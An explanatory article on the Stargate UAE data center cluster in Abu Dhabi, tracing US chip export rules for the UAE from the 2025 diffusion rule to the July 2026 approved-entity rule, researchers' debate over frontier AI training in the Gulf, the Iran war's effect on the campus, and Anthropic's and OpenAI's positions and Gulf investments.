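# Stargate UAE and the compute governance debate

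## The Abu Dhabi campus and the US chip rules

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI data centers under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, is to use it. The other partners are the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt project, the UAE-US AI Campus, which would be the largest AI campus outside the United States.

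The project depends on American-designed chips whose export the US government controls. Within eighteen months, US policy toward the UAE moved from a detailed system of caps to a list of approved recipients who need no license. Compute governance researchers study how governments can steer AI by controlling or monitoring access to processing power. They disagree about whether developers should train their most capable models in the Gulf, whether anyone can check what the chips are being used for, and how much influence Washington keeps once the chips have left the US.

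### Compute and why governments can control it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centers hold by the thousand. To train a model, the chips process huge amounts of data over weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips, which developers usually put close together because the chips constantly exchange results. Inference is running the finished model for users. One answer takes little compute, but many millions a day take a lot, and answers arrive sooner from a nearby data center. The same chips can generally do both jobs, so a site that opens for inference can later be used for training.

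Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their performance. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the performance measure in the US export rules and puts Nvidia's newer GB300 at about 3.8 H100s. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the site, instead counts 8-bit operations per second, about 2 × 10¹⁵ for each H100, and the two scales agree only roughly.

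*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through compute. A large training site needs so much electricity and cooling that outsiders can find it. Chips are physical goods, so a government can withhold them from a buyer, which it cannot easily do with a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and know what each can do. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. Sastry and colleagues also caution that better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, and that heavy-handed controls can intrude on privacy and concentrate power.

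Stargate UAE fits the first part of this argument well. Epoch AI could date the start of land clearing to June 9, 2025. But a satellite picture shows a data center's size and very little about the work inside.

### The project and its progress

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it on 10 square miles and operate it with American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The two governments reserved its compute for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and for approved cloud providers. These companies could use the campus to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi.

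A week later, the partners announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The cluster, with its first 200 megawatts expected in 2026, would be the first foreign site of Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure program. In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate data centers in the United States. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

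G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. According to Reuters, he controls the company. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is constructing the buildings, and Epoch AI thinks that G42 will probably own the chips too and that OpenAI will use them. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD, so OpenAI may not remain the campus's only large American customer or partner.

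The opening date has moved within 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the date as "before the end of this year". In September, Reuters sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection, even as the UAE revised its plans for the wider campus after Iranian attacks on the Gulf. By early December, neither G42 nor OpenAI appeared to have announced an opening.

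Epoch AI's page, updated on November 18, 2026, still listed the site as under construction, with no working capacity. Its latest satellite image, from November 16, 2025, shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI estimates that both will be running in December 2026. That estimate relies on the schedule of a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which is more than a year late and now due the same month. In the 2025 image, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman but were going up faster. A delay of several months would not be very surprising, since the estimate is based on a year-old image and another building's schedule.

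Epoch AI projects 253,000 H100-equivalents for those two buildings, at a cost of $7.6 billion. It expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, with 2.02 million H100-equivalents at a cost of $37.9 billion, somewhat above Reuters's figure of $30 billion. Five times the power would bring eight times the compute, presumably because later buildings would get newer chips. The 2028 date assumes eight more buildings of 100 megawatts each, none of which had visibly been started in the 2025 image.

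OpenAI's models already run on GPUs in UAE data centers. An Abu Dhabi pilot uses OpenAI's local inference service there to check food import applications against government rules, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Epoch AI lists nothing in operation at Stargate UAE, so those GPUs are probably elsewhere in the country.

### The diffusion rule

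Before 2025, a company in the UAE needed a US export license for any advanced AI chip. The Biden administration tried to replace these case-by-case decisions with a worldwide system called the diffusion rule, released on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal. Nearly all other countries, including the UAE, were in the middle tier.

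The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the official figures for the several ways a middle-tier country could obtain chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no license and did not count against any cap. Beyond that, ordinary buyers in each country shared an allowance of 50,000 GPUs, which their government could double by signing a security arrangement with Washington. The allowance covered the whole period through 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait.

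A local company that met US security standards could obtain far more chips by becoming a "National Verified End User". According to CSIS, its cap would have risen from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027. Based on Epoch AI's projection, the first phase of Stargate UAE would have barely fit under the 2026 cap if G42 had qualified. The full gigawatt would have been about six times the 2027 cap.

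The remaining route was through trusted companies from the United States and its closest allies. Each could place up to 7% of its total AI compute in any one middle-tier country, so a firm with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in the UAE. American firms also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries.

The stated aim of these shares was to keep frontier training (the training of the most capable models) in the United States and allied countries. The rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It restricted the export of closed models' weights but not of openly published weights, and made trusted companies meet 19 requirements, ranging from staff vetting to the disposal of old chips. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi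 project, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Real training runs reach only part of peak speed and often use slower 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching the threshold would take perhaps two weeks in practice.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, would not enforce it. A law firm's note on Mondaq points out that this did not formally repeal the rule and left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued on May 31 of that year that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau still needed a license for advanced chips wherever they operated.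 The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, also issued a decision on the policy. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the decision would change little in practice because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

After the diffusion rule ended, Emirati buyers went back to applying for licenses, now without a published cap. BIS kept enforcing license requirements for several groups of countries, among them Country Group D:4, which covers missile technology concerns and includes the UAE.

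### The May 2025 framework and the November licenses

Two days after dropping the rule, the administration presented its bilateral alternative alongside the campus. In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce mentioned joint work on verifying customers' identities and safeguards against diversion, in which parties the United States wants to exclude obtain chips or the use of them. The chip numbers come from Reuters, which reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

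In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed G42 to buy a smaller quantity, the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. It approved the same amount for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

The diffusion rule counted H100-equivalents, while the later arrangements counted new chips, so the figures are hard to compare directly. The table converts them at CSIS's ratio and assumes that all chips under the May 2025 framework would be GB300s.

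| Allowance | H100-equivalents | GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule: order without a license | 1,700 | 450 |
| Diffusion rule: basic country cap through 2027 | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| Diffusion rule: one qualifying local company by end of 2027 | 320,000 | 84,400 |
| May 2025 framework: whole UAE, each year | 1,900,000 | 500,000 |
| May 2025 framework: G42's share, each year | 380,000 | 100,000 |
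| November 2025 license: G42 | 133,000 | 35,000 |

On these assumptions, G42's reported share for a single year was larger than the total the diffusion rule would have let it accumulate by the end of 2027. The November license covered about a third of that share.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS wrote the policy into regulation with a final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that took effect on July 10, 2026. The rule moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which is made up mostly of close US allies. Under BIS's enforcement policy, that move alone would have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved entities.

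The list covers all UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. These agencies and companies may also receive certain other sensitive goods without a license, including some military goods. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are approved only for advanced computing items. G42's entry names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, the builder of Stargate UAE, does not appear on the list.

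A shipment is exempt from the license requirement only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and every end user are approved entities. The purchaser and any intermediary do not have to be approved. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, though BIS said it intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor. Approved entities must also still comply with separate license requirements based on a product's end use or end user. The rule does not cap the number of chips.

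Companies that want to join the list apply to BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The diffusion rule had required the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy to review applicants for trusted status.

The American companies' approvals have no end date, but those of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said that if the two have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply like any other firm to keep their status. The rule does not define what becoming a US company would involve.

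## Researchers' views on training frontier AI in the Gulf

The July 2026 rule put no cap on chips for approved entities, so how much frontier training happens in Abu Dhabi now depends largely on the companies and the Emirati government. Before the two presidents unveiled the campus, researchers were already arguing over whether any should happen there. Opponents want to keep frontier training in the United States or other democracies. Others would accept limited chip exports with conditions, while supporters expect Gulf money and electricity to strengthen American AI.

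### Opposition, conditions and support

A year before the deal, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that America, "not some dictator in the Middle East", must control the core infrastructure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches human ability across the board. He wanted the United States to expand its power supply quickly and build the largest clusters at home.

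Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticized the May 2025 deals in ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*. He allowed that the security terms, which were still unpublished, might be strong enough to justify the deals. But on the public evidence, he thought Washington was giving authoritarian governments a lot of influence over the future in exchange for electricity and not much money. The host governments could at least cut the power to the data centers, whoever owned the chips. He would accept data centers in the Gulf under terms that did not depend on trusting those governments. They could still earn a return and have some compute for local use.

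In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed judging the deals by the number of chips, who receives them, the security measures and what the United States gets in return. They preferred dividing the chips among several companies, ideally American subsidiaries or joint ventures. A government could still seize several owners' data centers and combine them, but they thought this would be difficult. In return for the chips, they most wanted Gulf governments to limit investment in China's AI and chip industries.

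The same two researchers wrote more sharply in *Foreign Policy* that month, comparing large chip sales to Russia's sale of Alaska, in which Russia gave up a resource before it knew the resource's value. The article also appears as LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*.

Lennart Heim, a compute researcher then at the think tank RAND, is among those who would accept exports on conditions. In January 2025 he, Winter-Levy and two CSIS researchers published CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* after visiting the country. They thought the United States could support Microsoft's data center projects there but should be cautious about the UAE's wider plans. The paper came out four months before the 5-gigawatt announcement, so it does not assess Stargate UAE. The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs, though not those of the RAND participants,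 and had no say over the text.

Helen Toner, then interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former OpenAI board member, also thought that whether to train frontier AI in the Gulf depended on the terms. In September 2025 she told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that there was a natural trade to make, because the United States has chips but slow permitting and a strained grid, while the Gulf has land, sunlight and oil. She saw few drawbacks if Americans controlled the sites as fully as they control a military base. She was more worried about deals that gave the host governments ownership or use of the chips. The UAE bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents, and she thought its rulers' priority was to stay in power.

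CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* is more hopeful about the partnerships, provided they include rules on transparency, accountability and security. It also warns that the time to set such terms may be running out as China improves its own chips.

The supporters' case is mainly economic. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), published by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the deals would increase the compute available to American companies. Gulf funds can borrow or raise money cheaply and will back speculative projects that the finance chiefs of American cloud companies resist. The region also has spare energy, while American grids are reaching their limits. Data centers full of American hardware would also tie the UAE and Saudi Arabia to American suppliers. Patel and colleagues saw security risks but thought Washington could address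 them all.

### How many chips would matter

Heim gave the most quoted measure of the full campus. In a post that appears in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, he wrote that five gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count each chip of this generation as about 2.5 H100s, which would put the campus at up to about 6.25 million H100-equivalents.

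A later figure implies a similar total. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 of the newer GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which works out to nearly 2.9 kilowatts each. At that rate, five gigawatts would power 1.75 million GB300s, or about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at CSIS's ratio of 3.8.

The more disputed number is how many chips Emirati companies would control. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy gave rough thresholds in May 2025:

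- Tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk, if the main aim was to keep frontier development in the United States. Even that many could support nuclear weapons modeling and sophisticated intelligence analysis.
- More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers.
- More than a million by 2027 for a single company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

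G42 would reportedly have received 100,000 chips a year under the May 2025 framework. The table shows what that means at both ratios.

| G42's chips | At 2.5 H100-equivalents each | At 3.8 each |
|---|---|---|
| License of November 2025: 35,000 | 87,500 | 133,000 |
| Reported share, one year: 100,000 | 250,000 | 380,000 |
| Reported share, two years: 200,000 | 500,000 | 760,000 |
| Reported share, three years: 300,000 | 750,000 | 1,140,000 |

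Two years of G42's share would exceed 400,000 at either ratio. Reaching a million would take three full years of the newer chips. The license G42 actually received in 2025 covered between a fifth and a third of 400,000, and only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived before the July 2026 rule.

These thresholds are already becoming outdated because Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy based them on where they expected the frontier to be. They thought a company with 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 would be about a year behind. As the largest American clusters grow, a company with the same number of chips in Abu Dhabi falls further behind, even though its chips can do as much as before.

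It also matters whether chips that G42 owns and OpenAI uses count as Emirati. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, with chips that G42 will probably own, would reach about twice the highest threshold. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025), Washington might particularly fear that the UAE would take over all the chips for a national project if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented parts of it. But as long as OpenAI decides what runs on the chips, they add to an American developer's compute. The thresholds work better for G42's own share than for a site that an Emirati company owns and an American one uses.

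### Whether Gulf chips come at America's expense

Opponents and supporters disagree most directly about where the chips would otherwise go. If American companies would have installed them at home, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American data centers, but if those companies lacked the electricity to run them, sending them to the Gulf increases the total compute in use.

Mowshowitz assumed that the supply of advanced chips is more or less fixed and that the big American technology companies can afford to buy all of it. Under these assumptions, Gulf money changes who gets the chips but not how many there are. He acknowledged that the money would matter much more if he was wrong about this. He saw the American power shortage as a policy choice, since the country has plenty of natural gas and could make it easier to build power plants.

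The supporters are right that power is a constraint. CSIS cites a US Department of Energy estimate that data centers could use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028. Five gigawatts is only about 1% of average US electricity use, but a developer needs it at particular sites, with grid connections and permits.

The consultancy PwC forecast that the UAE would generate 26.6 gigawatts of power in 2030 and use 21.2 gigawatts domestically, leaving a surplus of 5.4 gigawatts. Heim and his co-authors found that a tenth of that surplus would run about 300,000 H100s. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would use almost a fifth of it. The full campus would use more than nine tenths, unless the UAE builds more power plants than PwC counted. However, PwC's demand forecast already included some growth in data centers.

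Speed is a weaker argument for the Gulf than supporters often suggest. UAE officials told the CSIS delegation that their part of the world "still remembers how to build", and pointed to four nuclear reactors finished in just under 12 years. Two recent reactors in the American state of Georgia took 14 years. The gap is small for data centers, though. Two of the analysts behind Just Security's 2026 article had modeled the economics and found that connecting a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and about two years in the United States. When Khazna announced the data center in Ajman in October 2024, it said construction would take 15 to 18 months, but the site is now due in December 2026.

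An average for 100-megawatt sites shows how long a typical project takes, but not how many gigawatt-sized sites a developer can find. Large American cloud and AI companies told the CSIS delegation that the UAE was at least as attractive as the United States, especially for gigawatt sites, if Washington kept approving licenses quickly.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, offered another answer to the worry about displacement. He said the UAE would also fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. That would help if American projects are short of money, but not if they are short of chips, because the two sites would compete for the same supply. Just Security pointed out in 2025 that the campus could also reduce the pressure for reform in the US, since companies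 that can build in Abu Dhabi have less reason to lobby for American permits and power lines.

Mowshowitz is probably closer to the truth in any given quarter. Chip factories cannot expand quickly, so a chip for Abu Dhabi generally comes out of another customer's order, and the United States loses nothing only if that customer lacked the power to run it. Over several years, the supporters' argument becomes stronger, because extra Gulf demand could pay for more chip production. Neither side has shown how many chips were waiting for power in the United States. At the scale of G42's 2025 license, the effect is small either way, since xAI's largest site alone already had about 200,000 high-end chips that year.

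### The war and the new plan for the campus

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, changed the economics of building in the Gulf. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again.

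Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war.

The analysts in Just Security estimated how the fighting would affect returns. They assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The delay alone would turn a two-month lead into a four-month lag. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to cost $37.9 billion, so the insurance would come to about $190 million a year.

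The researchers called these three assumptions relatively conservative, but a lasting peace would change all of them. A government that wants AI capacity for its own reasons may also accept a lower return than a private investor would.

The UAE is reconsidering the single 10-square-mile campus. Four sources told Reuters in September that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The new design includes jamming equipment and interceptors against drones and missiles, and may add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's details. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and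 timing.

Spreading the data centers out would make the largest training runs harder, because distance slows the traffic between chips. Developers can train across several sites with fast connections, but doing so is more complex and less efficient. Inference would be affected much less, since separate buildings can serve separate users. In 2025 an unnamed American official said that the world's most powerful training facility in 2029 might be in the UAE. The new plan makes that less likely, but frontier training there is still possible, since the first gigawatt is to stay in one place and would itself be a very large cluster.

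The Emiratis may not want to use most of the compute for training. G42 executives told the CSIS delegation that they could build about 5 gigawatts in the UAE and that most of it would run finished models. The country also depends heavily on foreign specialists. By one estimate in Just Security, only about 15% of its AI talent studied in the UAE, while nearly 70% of American AI talent studied in the United States. Emirati companies would therefore find it harder to train a frontier model than you would expect from the number of chips they have. An American company using the same site would not have this problem, because it could run the training from the United States.

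### China and loss of control

Most of this debate is about China. Supporters want to have the Gulf adopt American technology before Chinese companies can offer their own. The Middle East Institute's *Why US Should Build Data Centers Dubai and Riyadh* warns that China would quickly fill the gap if Washington turned willing partners away.

China could not have replaced the United States as the Gulf's chip supplier in 2025. Public estimates in Just Security put China's production of Huawei AI chips that year at about 400,000, all weaker than Nvidia's best and probably too few for China's own demand. The UAE alone was to get 500,000 American chips a year. The first planned deployment of Huawei AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. Patel and colleagues also thought that Huawei had no capacity to spare for exports, but concluded that the United States should win the region's business while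 that lasted. This is a reasonable argument for selling to the Gulf early, but it does not show that Washington had to accept weak terms, since the UAE had no comparable supplier.

Opponents and cautious researchers worry about China too, mainly that it could get the chips, use them without owning them, or get the models. They also worry about how much power the Emirati government would gain, a concern that would remain even if it cut all ties with China.

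Researchers say much less about loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously and complained that the public debate ignored the possibility that superintelligence would kill everyone. He then largely set it aside in his post on the deal to judge the policy by the administration's own goal of beating China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy ask who governs the AI systems in these data centers, but their concern is misuse and national control.

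Speaking about AI in general in her interview with Wiblin, Toner said that people who fear losing control of it often prefer a small number of developers, because a few can coordinate more easily and are easier for governments to regulate. But she worries that this would leave a very powerful technology in very few hands, which has usually gone badly. If OpenAI trained models in Abu Dhabi, the number of developers would not grow, but the United States might need the UAE government's cooperation to inspect or stop a dangerous training run.

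## What AI developers have said about the diffusion rule and the Gulf deals

Fortune (2025) reported in March that the big AI companies had all urged the Trump administration to revise the diffusion rule, but they wanted different revisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier. Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia, which sell cloud services or chips, objected to limits on their foreign business. Each company had money at stake, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since built closer ties with Gulf investors.

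### Anthropic's support for the rule

About two weeks before the diffusion rule's compliance date, Anthropic told the Commerce Department in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it "strongly supports" the rule. In its earlier recommendations to the White House, the company had asked for stronger chip controls but, as Semafor noted, had not cited the rule.

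Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive advantage. The rule would hold China to chips below a fixed performance threshold while American chips kept improving. By 2027, countries limited to the older chips could pay ten times more to train AI. Anthropic therefore wanted the controls to take effect immediately, while Chinese chips were still well behind.

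Another part of the submission applies more directly to the Gulf. Anthropic argued that without caps, AI data centers would move abroad, as chip, solar panel and battery manufacturing had, because some governments would offer American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy. It said chips and grid equipment were too scarce to build data centers both at home and overseas in the near term, and that within three to five years the United States could come to depend on foreign data centers for inference and perhaps for training. Like Mowshowitz's criticism of the Gulf deals, this argument depends on the supply of chips being nearly fixed.

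Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) summarizes the three main changes it requested:

- **Tiers:** Middle-tier countries with secure data centers should be able to get more chips by signing agreements with Washington. The full submission adds that countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign one before hosting more than 50,000 chips from US companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with China's military.
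- **Small orders:** The government should lower the limit of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, below which an order needed no license. Smugglers could otherwise place repeated orders just under it.
- **Enforcement:** BIS should get more money to enforce the controls.

Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights. It asked the government not to pause the rule while revising it, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the deadline.

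The first request would have loosened the rule for some countries, possibly including the UAE. The US-UAE framework of May 2025 was also an agreement between governments with promises to prevent diversion. But Anthropic wanted such agreements to work within a system of national caps and minimum domestic shares, which the administration abandoned.

The submission's evidence on smuggling is uneven. One of its major cases involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each. An H100 costs about $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, so these were not advanced AI chips. In another example, smugglers hid processors in a fake pregnancy belly, but the article Anthropic cites describes ordinary Intel computer processors. Nvidia publicly dismissed such stories as tall tales. A Singapore case is much more relevant because prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips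 to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. None of the specific cases in the submission went through the Gulf.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule too. It buys large amounts of compute but does not sell chips or run a cloud business, so caps on foreign data centers would do it little harm and might leave more chips for developers in the United States. Strict controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. That interest cannot fully explain its position, since OpenAI buys compute on a similar scale and wanted looser limits. In July 2025, two months after the administration dropped the rule, Anthropic still called strict export controls a crucial next step.

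### Gulf investment in Anthropic

That same month, WIRED obtained an internal message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He added that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.

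Amodei had argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In 2024 he turned down Saudi money, citing national security, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the new plan an ethical reversal.

Amodei distinguished between taking money and sending chips. WIRED reported that he still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military power or pressure democracies. He also conceded that the prospect of money in later funding rounds might give investors some soft power over Anthropic.

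The Qatar Investment Authority joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described the investment as Anthropic's first opening to Middle Eastern sovereign wealth. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) named the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as one of five co-leads of a funding round. Anthropic listed MGX again among the significant investors in its next round, and Zawya reported that Qatar's fund also took part.

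| Anthropic funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |

The Gulf share of the February round may have been small. Two days before the announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be at most about 3% of the round. Anthropic's announcement does not include the amount either fund invested.

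Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, counted MGX among those who gained most. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both MGX and G42, one of MGX's founding partners. A fund with close ties to G42, the builder of Stargate UAE, has therefore profited from Anthropic, which warned against moving AI data centers overseas.

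In his message, Amodei reversed Anthropic's policy on Gulf money but did not change its stated position on chip exports. A minority stake does not give Abu Dhabi any chips or model weights. He described a risk that Anthropic would find it harder to refuse later requests from investors it still needed. The stock market listing probably reduces that risk, because Anthropic can now raise money from the public.

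### OpenAI's case for building with the UAE

In March 2025, OpenAI's global affairs chief sent the White House a submission that supported export controls to protect the American lead but asked for changes to the diffusion rule (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI wanted to add countries to the rule's top tier if they would "commit to democratic AI principles", meaning that they would use AI in ways that give their citizens more freedom. It also proposed looking at exports through a "commercial growth lens", which would take into account the size of the markets that American AI could reach.

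OpenAI called this approach commercial diplomacy. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, it described American exports as "incentive and leverage" for getting other countries to build on American technology. That May, OpenAI (2025) turned the idea into a program, OpenAI for Countries, and said many governments had asked for their own version of its Stargate data centers.

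The UAE became the program's first partner two weeks later. It was an awkward choice under OpenAI's own test, given the political repression that worried Toner. The UAE could in principle pass, because the test concerns how a country uses AI, not how it chooses its government. But the wording is loose enough that a company seeking a deal could claim almost any friendly government passes.

When it announced the cluster, OpenAI said the program would help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Sovereignty and coordination can conflict, because a country with full control of its AI would not need Washington's agreement on how to use it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the program a week later at a forum in Malaysia, where Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying "Infrastructure is destiny". He argued that local data centers would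 give countries more say over their future in AI, even though most could not afford to build a competitor to the leading developers.

Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* (2025) reports that OpenAI, like the Commerce Department, stressed how many people live within reach of Abu Dhabi. Their proximity is a reason to run inference there, but it does not show that they will become customers. The announcement also did not limit the site to inference, and it described Stargate as a plan to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world".

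OpenAI has commercial reasons to favor the project. If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI expects, OpenAI could use a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars without paying for it up front. It would also gain a large government customer and keep its ties to some of the few investors who can finance its growth.

The customer relationship grew on November 2, 2026, when chief executive Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, gives details of three:

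- The Abu Dhabi government's AI checks on food imports are the first pilot of a wider project for permits and certificates. Officials make the final decisions, and they can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it.
- The sovereign investor Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks, working with OpenAI and the G42 subsidiary Inception42.
- Inception42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE, and the two companies will build AI products for large organizations.

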